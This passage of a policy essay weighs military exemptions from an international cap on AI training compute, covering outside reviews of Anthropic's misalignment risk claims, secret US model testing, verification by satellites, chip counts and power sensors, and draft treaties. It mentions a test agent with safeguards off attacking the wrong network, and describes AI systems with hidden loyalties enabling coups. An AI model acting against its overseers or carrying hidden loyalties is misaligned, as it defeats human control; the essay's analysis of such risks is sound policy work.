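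The test conditions are also worrying for military programmes. In both sets of incidents, the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a released model from carrying out cyberattacks. An offensive cyber unit would do this routinely, rather than as a special condition as a company or testing institute does. If the unit's agent attacked the wrong network, the victim might be a foreign government with no way of knowing that the attack was an accident.

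AISI's example shows that government staff can make such mistakes and report them openly. AISI published its first account within about a week of July 28, the date in the incident's reference number. But it is a civilian research body that investigates AI risks for the public. A military laboratory that published a similar account would tell its enemies what its agents could do and where its defences had failed.

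### Who checks the companies, and who checks the state?

Companies have begun to let outsiders examine their safety claims, and these reviewers have sometimes disagreed with them. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, but found the argument inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the risk, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

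METR's October review covered the risk that Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or training. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

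If today's models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, an exempt programme would lose that protection by training larger ones. A ministry would then have to rely on safeguards, which were what the reviewers found least convincing at a company that has worked on them for years.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. Its newer arrangement gives outsiders more independence. In October six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Under the terms described in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't block their findings, but it can remove information in a few agreed categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

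In November, after another review with extensive access to private data, METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

This scrutiny is voluntary and has gaps. In METR's assessment of four companies in the spring, each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions, and acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with the companies. The reviews show that outsiders found errors and weak arguments that the company's own staff had let through, but they do not prove that scrutiny has prevented an accident.

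No government has published a comparable review of a classified AI programme. American agencies have inspectors general, and congressional committees can ask questions in secret, but Senator Warren's complaint about the Pentagon's AI contracts suggests that even Congress learns little. The Pentagon also has an independent office that tests weapons before full production, but Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025.

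The American government keeps even its tests of commercial models secret. The White House finished the framework for its voluntary 30-day reviews of new models at the start of August 2026. The tests concern hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not classified, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft, but the White House didn't publish it.

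Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and in September received 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Its lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, called the secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to release key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

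There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them, and an enemy might learn from the thresholds which abilities American agencies fear. Those reasons don't explain withholding the rules on who takes part and what happens when a model fails. The framework also doesn't describe how agencies test models they train themselves, but its secrecy suggests that the government would disclose even less about its own laboratories than about its checks on companies.

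Companies have secrets too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. A government could do the same with evaluators who hold security clearances. The United States has had a similar arrangement for its nuclear weapons plants since 1988. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency with access to classified information, investigates safety there and publishes many of its findings. Its remit excludes the safety of the weapons themselves. An AI body with the same limit could inspect data centres but not models.

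### When the government is the one misusing AI

A misuse cap with an exemption leaves governments free to misuse AI themselves, and vetting is no defence when the staff are following orders.

Repressive governments have needed many helpers. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informants to watch a population of 16 million. With AI, a small fraction of that workforce could read messages, follow people across cameras and write reports. Much of this may not need a model above the cap, so even a cap that also covered secret state programmes would leave much surveillance possible. Larger models would matter more for tasks that still take skilled people, such as planning operations, breaking into opponents' computers or running a ministry whose officials had resigned.

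Those officials and soldiers can also stop a seizure of power. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse. They describe leaders who deploy AI systems loyal only to them, developers who build in loyalties that nobody else can detect, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable models.

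An exemption would create that exclusive access by law. Without a cap, companies, courts, newspapers and opposition parties could use models about as good as the government's. If only the armed forces and intelligence services could train above the limit, everyone else would fall further behind them with each new generation of models. A cap with an exemption could therefore make this danger greater than it would be with no cap. A cap without exemptions would avoid the problem if the government obeyed it.

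Company leaders, like governments, could misuse exclusive access to advanced AI, and a cap on companies' training would limit that threat. In a democracy, voters, courts and legislators have at least some control over the armed forces, while few people outside a company can dismiss its chief executive. How much this favours an exempt state programme depends on the country and on whether anyone outside the executive branch knows what the programme is doing.

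Governments could reduce the danger by giving several institutions access to an exempt model, having independent teams check it for hidden loyalties, and training it to refuse unlawful orders. That training would conflict with what some armed forces want from their suppliers, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

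## Could inspectors check a cap inside secret facilities?

With the methods available in 2026, inspectors could probably count the chips in a classified data centre and confirm they were switched off. They couldn't yet prove that running chips were being used in compliance with a training cap without learning more than most defence ministries would allow. A cap without exemptions depends on solving this problem, because neither the United States nor China is likely to stop its own secret programmes unless it can believe the other has stopped too.

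### Why it can be dangerous to prove compliance

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spend so much on arms when an agreement could limit them more cheaply. They argue that states fear not only cheating but also what inspections would reveal. A state could dispel fears that it is cheating by opening its territory to inspectors, but inspectors who check a base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs to allow enough access to convince the other side, but not so much that it gains a military advantage.

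In their model, a state that has promised not to arm considers a secret attempt. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the state keeps its promise when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that the attempt succeeds within a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects it if it hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, which the cheater loses once the attempt comes to light. *G* is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if the other side catches it, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. With invented values of *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 10 and *k* = 1, *τ* must be at least 22 percent if *G* is 40, and at least 67 percent if *G* is 80.

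A training cap would probably need a high chance of detecting violations, because a state that cheated might gain a lot from a frontier model, and a big data centre can finish a training run within weeks. Fear of losing control would lower the chance needed, as in the earlier example of two rival states.

The host can safely reveal only so much to inspectors. Beyond some point, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. If the host would have to reveal more than that to prove its compliance, no agreement is possible. But if inspections exposed nothing of military value, the two states could always find an agreement that both preferred, however tempting it was to cheat.

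Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence but presumed that the programmes continued, and the United States invaded in 2003. A ministry that obeyed a cap on AI training but kept inspectors out of a data centre to protect its war plans could arouse the same suspicion.

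Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in the great powers' talks between the world wars and during the Cold War. Britain, for example, resisted inspections in the interwar years because they might have revealed its military weaknesses. The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is especially severe at sites that the armed forces run and that hold other secrets, such as a classified data centre.

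### What does an inspector need to know?

To check a training cap, an inspector needs three facts about a data centre, and each could tell a rival something useful.

| What the inspector must learn | What the answer could expose |
|---|---|
| How many chips the site holds | The scale of the host's military AI work |
| Whether the chips are training a model or running one | Busy periods, which might coincide with military operations |
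| How much computation a training run has used | How capable the host's next model may be |

Checking these three facts does not require an inspector to read the training data, copy the model's weights or see what missions the model supports, the things a ministry most needs to protect. In principle, this makes a data centre easier to inspect than a missile base, where an inspector can hardly avoid seeing the defences. But an inspector who walks through the data centre may learn much more than the three facts.

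The host also has to reveal where its chips are. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would gather chips into declared sites, partly because other governments could then disable them more easily. It also authorises military action, as a last resort, against anyone trying to build superintelligence. An army that declared its data centres under such a treaty would give their locations to a rival that might later be authorised to attack them.

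### Satellite images and power use

Inspectors can use satellites to look for data centres without the host country's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

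Scher and colleagues make similar estimates of what intelligence services could find. They think sites with more than 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide, and that the services could probably locate sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The table compares these estimates with the time each site would need to reach a cap if its chips ran at 40 percent of full speed.

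| H100s at the site | Power use | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Could intelligence services find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 3 days | 1 month | Very likely |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 1 month | 9.5 months | Probably |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 9.5 months | 8 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 8 years | 79 years | Difficult |

Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic, which would cut these times by about 60 percent.

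A higher cap is therefore easier to check from outside. A site would need about 8,000 H100s to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, which is close to the size satellites can find. It would need only about 800 to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. If governments lowered the cap to match a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, it would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in about two years.

A government might also hide its site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though a site near the top of that range would be hard to conceal. Their estimate of what satellites can find rests on one public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues think large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet. If they are right, searching for existing sites would be easier now than after governments build secret ones.

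Satellites are less useful once everyone knows where a site is. An image of a data centre on an air base shows roughly how big it is, and its power use puts an upper limit on how many chips can be running. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), governments could already use power monitoring to make rough estimates of this kind. But power use alone isn't enough to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The weapons simulations on El Capitan would be hard to tell from training for the same reason.

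### Chip inventories

Sales records can show how many chips a country has, even if they don't show where the chips are. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. A treaty body could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

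The draft by Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s, including military ones. The declaration would list the location, type and number of the chips. Each country would have to update its declaration at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the sales records, since even classified programmes have probably bought their chips from traceable sellers at some point. This needs no new technology, but no international register of AI chips exists yet.

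A reliable chip count could be enough for a small site. A ministry with only 100 H100s in a classified server room could show inspectors that it would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would like to spare small data centres from further monitoring. But they warn that better algorithms and training spread over several sites may make it unsafe to ignore even data centres with a few hundred chips. At a large site, a count shows only what the host could train, not whether it has kept to the cap.

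### Managed access

Managed access is inspection under agreed restrictions that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for it. Any party may request a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, including a military base. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may show the inspectors only some of the buildings, which they choose at random. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance in another way.

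Inspectors at a classified data centre could follow a fixed route past covered screens, count the racks of chips, and compare some of the serial numbers with the register. They could also confirm that chips were switched off. Logging off the computers would stop the activity that AI inspectors had come to check, though it makes sense when inspectors are looking for chemicals. A short visit under these rules would show how many chips the site had, but very little about what they were used for during the rest of the year.

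Governments and the convention's inspectors have practised challenge inspections, but no party has ever requested a real one. So nobody knows how a major power would behave if foreign inspectors arrived at one of its most secret bases.

Scher and colleagues propose continuous monitoring at declared sites, at first with inspectors who have regular physical access to the chips. Article VII(5) of their draft agreement allows lighter treatment of sensitive sites, with more automated checks, less access for foreigners and tighter security. They intend this for military and intelligence data centres, and concede that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

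If the treaty's technical body can't tell whether a site's chips are being used within the rules, the host must switch them off and let inspectors verify that they stay off. Inspectors could enforce this rule with today's technology, but an army would lose the use of its existing models as well as the ability to train new ones. Better monitoring equipment would therefore benefit the host as much as the inspectors.

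### Sensors and chips that report computation

The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles let inspectors monitor certain former missile factories from outside. They could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, large vehicles leaving the site. Engineers now hope to monitor a data centre's power and network cables in a similar way.

For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program was trained on the current drawn when the chip was idle or running a model, and then flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training Kimpson had disguised. When it monitored the chip continuously, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay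 of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

A ministry might accept such a sensor because it stays outside the chip and doesn't read any data. But Kimpson tested one chip and a model with only 168 million weights. If 10,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour. They would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at once, which a large training run should cause.

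The program also needs complete, unfalsified recordings of the permitted work. With one incomplete set, it missed all 188 episodes without raising an alarm. Inspectors could catch some such failures by giving the monitor work they know is training.

Kimpson's method distinguishes training from other work but doesn't measure the size of a training run. If an agency may train models below the cap, inspectors need to know how much computation it has used. A secure counter on the chip could record this. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia built its counters for debugging, not for convincing a rival government. Ansari concludes that secure counters still need research and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

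Each side also has to trust the equipment. An army may suspect that a counter designed by its rival contains a spying device, and the rival may suspect that the army has altered one the army built. Ansari argues that the equipment needn't be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is also how the IAEA approaches nuclear inspections.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that doesn't require a processor both sides trust. Devices on every cable into or out of the data centre would record hashes, which are short codes computed from the data passing through. A hash doesn't reveal the data, but an auditor can later use it to check that the host has handed over the same data, unaltered. The host would send the data to a separate facility that tests compliance without disclosing the contents.

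When Cankaya and colleagues published the design in June, they had not yet built a demonstration device, which they expected would take a small team a few months. Even if the design works, a classified site would have to send intelligence reports or military plans to the testing facility whenever an auditor asked for them, so the ministry would need great confidence in that facility.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining six methods so that one can catch what another misses: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. It concludes that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

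Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but they may work poorly in secret projects, whose staff have passed security checks and can go to prison for talking. Scher and colleagues propose requiring governments to offer whistleblowers asylum, which would help only those who could leave the country.

Inspectors could visit a site more or less often depending on the data from its equipment. Daley describes a joint body that would compare chip records with inventories and other evidence, and ask for managed access if the comparison suggested a violation. A ministry might tolerate occasional visits more easily than permanent inspectors, but the visits would be useless if it could refuse them.

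### Can a government refuse an inspection?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government can't refuse a challenge inspection. The convention's Executive Council can stop one only if three quarters of its members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 allows the US president to deny an inspection of any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security. No president is known to have used this power, and using it to block a challenge inspection would break the convention. Congress would probably want at least as much protection for classified AI sites.

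The United States negotiated a similar exclusion in its Additional Protocol with the IAEA, in force since 2009. Additional protocols give the agency more information and wider access so that it can look for undeclared nuclear work. The American one excludes activities of "direct national security significance" to the United States, along with associated places and information, and the US government decides what the exclusion covers.

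The exclusion barely weakens nuclear inspections, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state and the IAEA isn't trying to prove that the country has no weapons. But a full-coverage AI training cap would apply to the sites that such an exclusion closes to inspectors. If China could also exclude sites, neither government could check the programmes that worried it most.

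Scher and colleagues base their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its voting rule. Every member of the proposed executive council, at first only the United States and China, must approve an inspection. The host then has 24 hours to grant access, during which officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country could receive up to 20 such inspections a year, far more than the number Kennedy and Khrushchev argued over.

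Either government could therefore veto an inspection of its own secret data centre. Both may need this power before they agree to join, but it removes the main advantage of a challenge inspection. The draft tries to compensate by having each country gather its own intelligence and forbidding either to interfere with the other's satellites. A veto would arouse suspicion, but Iraq's experience suggests that suspicion can be a poor guide to what a government is hiding.

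### How an exemption weakens checks on civilian training

If a cap covers everyone and requires governments to declare their clusters, any undeclared cluster is a violation, and inspectors who find one don't have to prove what its chips were doing. If the cap exempts military programmes and lets them stay secret, the government can say that the cluster is military. Inspectors could test that claim only by entering a site that the exemption closes to them. Exempting military sites from inspection but not from the cap causes the same problem.

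In 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that it suspected contained waste from secret plutonium production. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's rules did not exempt a site merely because it was military, so its board could find North Korea in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. With a broad military exemption, North Korea could have argued that its refusal was lawful.

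An exemption also undermines chip inventories. Suppose sales records show that a country has a million H100s, and inspectors find 950,000 of them at declared civilian sites. Under a full-coverage cap, the government would have to account for the other 50,000. With a military exemption, it could say the armed forces had them. At 40 percent of full speed, those chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months, and inspectors couldn't tell whether the model was for the army or a company.

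Whistleblowers would face the same uncertainty. An engineer at an undeclared data centre might recognise a training run above the cap but not know whether the exemption covered it. If it did, reporting the run could reveal a lawful military secret.

Governments could complete the inventory by declaring how many chips their exempt programmes had, without letting inspectors see what the chips did. Inspectors could then treat any chips still unaccounted for as a possible violation. But the declaration would reveal the size of those programmes, which may be one of the secrets governments wanted the exemption to protect.

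## How do draft treaties treat military programmes, and what compromises are possible?

The main draft treaties that would ban large training runs cover armed forces as well as companies. Researchers and campaigners wrote them without any government's backing, so they show what a cap could contain but aren't evidence that states would agree to it. Negotiators who wanted no military exemption would probably still start from one of these drafts. If governments insisted on a concession for their armed forces, several compromises short of a full exemption would be possible.

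### The proposals compared

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes the plainest wording. Each country that joined would prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the compute cap.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has produced two versions of its draft treaty. The earlier, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues wrote the later one. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a cap on AI training that would exempt only one international laboratory.

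Some proposals would not ban large training runs. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would have an international body certify countries whose rules on civilian AI meet a common standard. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed alongside their review, would require audits above a threshold. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage.

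| Proposal | Limit on training | Armed forces | Who may exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | Covered by name | Nobody, unless an international agency finds that it is safe to lift the ban |
| MAGIC | 10²⁴ FLOP | Covered, since the ban applies to every other developer | The joint laboratory |
| MIRI's earlier draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | Covered as part of the state | Anyone with approval from two thirds of a 15-member council |
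| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Covered, with lighter inspection of sensitive sites | Anyone with the technical body's approval, unless the United States or China objects |
| Trager and colleagues | Extra oversight above 10²⁴ FLOP | Outside the scheme | Developers that meet the standard |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audits above a threshold | No separate rule in the summary | Developers that pass the audits |
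| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | None | The likeliest targets of sabotage | Any state whose rivals tolerate it |

### What an army would give up

Miotti's treaty would restrict armed forces the most, because it bans possessing and using large models as well as training them. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a defence ministry with a copy on its own computers would have to delete it. The Pentagon would probably lose nearly every model on its classified networks. In return, it would at first get little assurance that China was complying. Each country would report its own large concentrations of chips, and the treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, even if governments were still negotiating access for outside investigators.

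Both MIRI drafts leave existing models in use and restrict further training. Each country promises not to train with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. This covers a ministry's laboratory without mentioning it. Further training of an existing model may use at most 10²³ FLOP. About 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed could reach that limit in three days, so even a fairly small hidden site could break this rule.

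An army would also need permission for medium-sized training runs. Under the later draft, by Scher and colleagues, a country must report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance, hand over the code and give the treaty's technical body supervised access to all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. The draft's notes require inspectors to keep classified data secret but don't exempt it from review. A Chinese inspector could therefore hold up a medium-sized Pentagon run that used intelligence reports as training data.

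The earlier draft has less strict rules for militaries in this respect. Only the international agency reviews the run, and the run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency shares information about the run with other governments only if it finds a violation.

Scher and colleagues' list of possible monitoring tools also includes a mechanism that would let the treaty's executive council disable chips remotely if it can't verify compliance. The council acts by consensus, so the United States could block the mechanism's use on American chips. Even so, the mechanism would be hard to reconcile with Trump's June memorandum, in which he told agencies to make sure that no adversary can disable a system that troops depend on.

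### Who could grant a military exception?

Article IV(4) of the later MIRI draft lets the technical body authorise training above the cap for particular activities, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The clause doesn't list military work but doesn't rule it out, because it also covers other activities that the body's director-general considers safe. The United States and China, the only initial members of the executive council, can each veto an exception.

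A military exception would therefore need the main rival's consent. This might happen as a trade, in which the United States accepted one large Chinese training run in return for one of its own. The technical body would oversee both runs, which an ordinary exemption wouldn't require. Other countries would have no vote, although they would share any danger of loss of control.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a version in which an exception needs two thirds of a 15-member council, or ten votes. Neither the United States nor China could block an exception alone, and they couldn't pass one without other countries' votes. Countries without frontier laboratories would have good reason to refuse, since the model would put them at risk and they wouldn't have access to it. This rule makes military exceptions unlikely, but it also makes the treaty harder for the United States and China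 to accept. Scher and colleagues instead give both countries a veto, because no AI agreement could work without them.

### One laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy and colleagues propose an international laboratory called MAGIC and would make all advanced AI development outside it illegal, which would rule out national military programmes. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and build more capable ones only after proving that its existing ones were safe. It would keep its computers off the internet and limit what its staff could see of each other's work, and it might be located in a neutral country such as Singapore.

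The plan for enforcing the ban has a gap for military programmes. Governments would at first rely on cloud-computing companies to refuse training runs that are too large, which would not stop a defence ministry that trains on its own machines. Hausenloy and colleagues would later add controls on the supply of chips, but by then a ministry might already have bought enough chips.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) also proposes that MAGIC maintain a "kill switch" for quickly halting dangerous development or withdrawing a model from use, with regular drills. Armed forces that relied on a model in wartime would have a strong reason to keep it out of reach of such a system.

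A joint laboratory could still lose control of its own models. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Tolga Bilge in which only a joint laboratory could train above 10²³ FLOP, and even the laboratory couldn't exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Hausenloy and colleagues instead rely on the laboratory to stop when it can't prove a model safe. Bilge's ceiling is safer if scientists might persuade themselves that their proof is good enough.

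### Certification, audits and sabotage

Trager and colleagues confine their scheme to civilian AI, which suits their plan to enforce it through trade restrictions. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to those countries. The import ban would hurt a company that sells abroad but not an army that exports nothing. The scheme is modelled partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose founding treaty excludes military aircraft. Passengers can fly safely under rules that don't bind air forces, but certifying companies would give little protection if a military laboratory lost control of its AI model.

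Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the largest models and of their developers' security and management. The institutes could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. Covering armies would be harder than under a simple cap, because auditors have to examine the model itself. If the treaty exempted armies, the institutes might pause a company's development over an unsafe method that a defence ministry kept using.

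Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival states to spy on each other's AI projects and sabotage any that threatens to give one state dominance. States would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, attack the data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. It needs no scope clause to cover military projects, which would be its most obvious targets. The threat works only if rivals discover a project in time and both sides know what would provoke an attack. An agreed cap could set that threshold, and Scher and colleagues combine a cap with the threat of sabotage, which they allow as a last resort against states that exceed the cap.

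### Free use of existing models, but no larger ones

Governments could let their armed forces use every existing model and forbid all new training above the cap. Scher and colleagues propose something close to this. This compromise would meet much of the Pentagon's current demand, since Hegseth's strategy mostly concerns models that companies have already trained. China might object that the cap would preserve the American lead.

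This compromise protects well against loss of control if the existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. This is less certain for newer models, because METR thinks Anthropic's July 2026 models may have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. An army could use such models to find better training methods and get more out of each run below the cap. The risk of misuse would stay roughly the same as when the treaty was signed, since people would keep the models they had but get no larger ones.

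The cut-off date is the weakest point. If every model finished before the treaty takes effect stays lawful, each laboratory has a reason to complete its largest training run before then. Miotti's ban on possession removes that reason, but armies would find such a treaty much harder to accept. Drafters could instead protect only the models that existed when negotiations began.

They would also have to add up the compute used in repeated training of the same model. The MIRI limits apply to each run separately, and runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. A thousand such runs in succession could give an old model almost 10²⁵ FLOP of further training.

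### A fixed and declared military quota

A treaty could allow each country's armed forces a fixed number of runs above the civilian cap, with a maximum size for each. Generals should find this easier to accept than a cap that covered all military runs, because they would get some models that companies couldn't build. A quota would also limit how many commercial runs move under defence contracts, since each one that moved would use up part of it.

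The cap's effect on the risk of losing control of AI depends on how many countries claim a share. If each large run has an independent 1 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, allowing the United States and China one run a year each would create a yearly risk of 2.0 percent. Allowing one for each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would raise it to 4.9 percent, about half the risk from the ten runs assumed without a cap. Giving weaker countries smaller shares would keep the total down, but they might resent this and leave the treaty. Japan's resentment of its smaller share contributed to its departure from the Washington Naval Treaty.

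A quota protects against misuse about as well as an exemption that keeps civilians away from the models. It also leaves fewer models for thieves to target.

Inspectors could partly check a quota by counting chips. One run of 10²⁶ FLOP a year takes about 8,000 H100s at 40 percent of full speed, so the treaty could limit a ministry to that many for training. But the ministry would want more chips to run its models, and inspectors would have to confirm that it wasn't training on those.

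A quota is most vulnerable to better training methods. If training efficiency triples every year, the maximum size of a training run would have to shrink by two thirds each year to hold armies to the same level of ability, and few ministries would promise that in advance.

### A facility that both sides watch

The United States and China could agree to train large military models only at a facility that both monitored. In the fullest version, they would share one programme, and both armies would use the resulting model.

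In the earlier example of two rival states, a large model was worth 1 to each army, and each programme reduced the payoff to each state by 100 times its chance of causing loss of control. If the states share a programme, both get the benefit and face the danger of one programme instead of two. If the chance is 0.2 percent, sharing is worth 0.8 to each, compared with 0.6 for separate exempt programmes and 0 for a full-coverage cap. At 2 percent, the values are −1, −3 and 0. Equal rivals should therefore always prefer sharing to separate exemptions, and should prefer a full-coverage cap to both once the chance exceeds 1 percent.

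A country that expects to win is harder to persuade. Suppose that separate programmes would give the United States a net advantage of 2 over China, on top of the benefit of 1 from having a large model at all. Separate programmes would then be worth 3 to the United States, minus 200 times the chance that each programme causes loss of control. These amounts cancel out at a chance of 1.5 percent, so the United States would prefer separate programmes below that and a full-coverage cap above it. A shared programme would never be its first choice, but it could still be a settlement, because below 1 percent both countries would do better with it than with a full-coverage cap.

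A single programme would also end the race between the two laboratories, which should leave more time for safety. There would be only one set of weights to protect from criminals, but staff from rival states would work beside those weights every day. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between inclusion and security, and suggest that many countries join the ban while only a few take part in the most advanced research.

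The greatest weakness is that either country could copy the frontier model and leave, taking trained staff and the methods used to produce the model. Finke also warns that a global project would need perhaps unprecedented political cooperation and, if it succeeded, could become powerful relative to any one of the states that created it.

### The same limit, without publication

A ministry that mainly wants secrecy could obey the cap and admit inspectors while keeping its declarations from the public. The START treaty is a precedent. According to Scher and colleagues, it included a classified agreement to exchange the coordinates and site diagrams of declared strategic weapons, so the two sides shared data that was withheld from the public.

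A treaty could also keep reports on military AI training from rivals. MIRI's earlier draft does this for lawful training runs by keeping the details within the international agency. The later draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, which makes cheating harder but reveals information about each country's armed forces to the other.

This kind of secrecy does not weaken a cap's protection against loss of control, since nobody may train a model above the cap and inspectors can still enter. It may help slightly against misuse by criminals, who would learn less about where the chips are and how well they are guarded. It would also make it harder for courts and newspapers to find out if a government used a lawful model against its own citizens. This compromise would persuade only governments whose main objection is to disclosure, because it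 offers nothing to a ministry that wants a larger model.

Its weak point is that it depends on a small group of inspectors, whose mistakes outsiders couldn't notice. Both MIRI drafts let the director-general publish details if doing so may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. In the later draft, however, the United States and China appoint the director-general and can recall them.

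### A civilian cap first, with a date for armies

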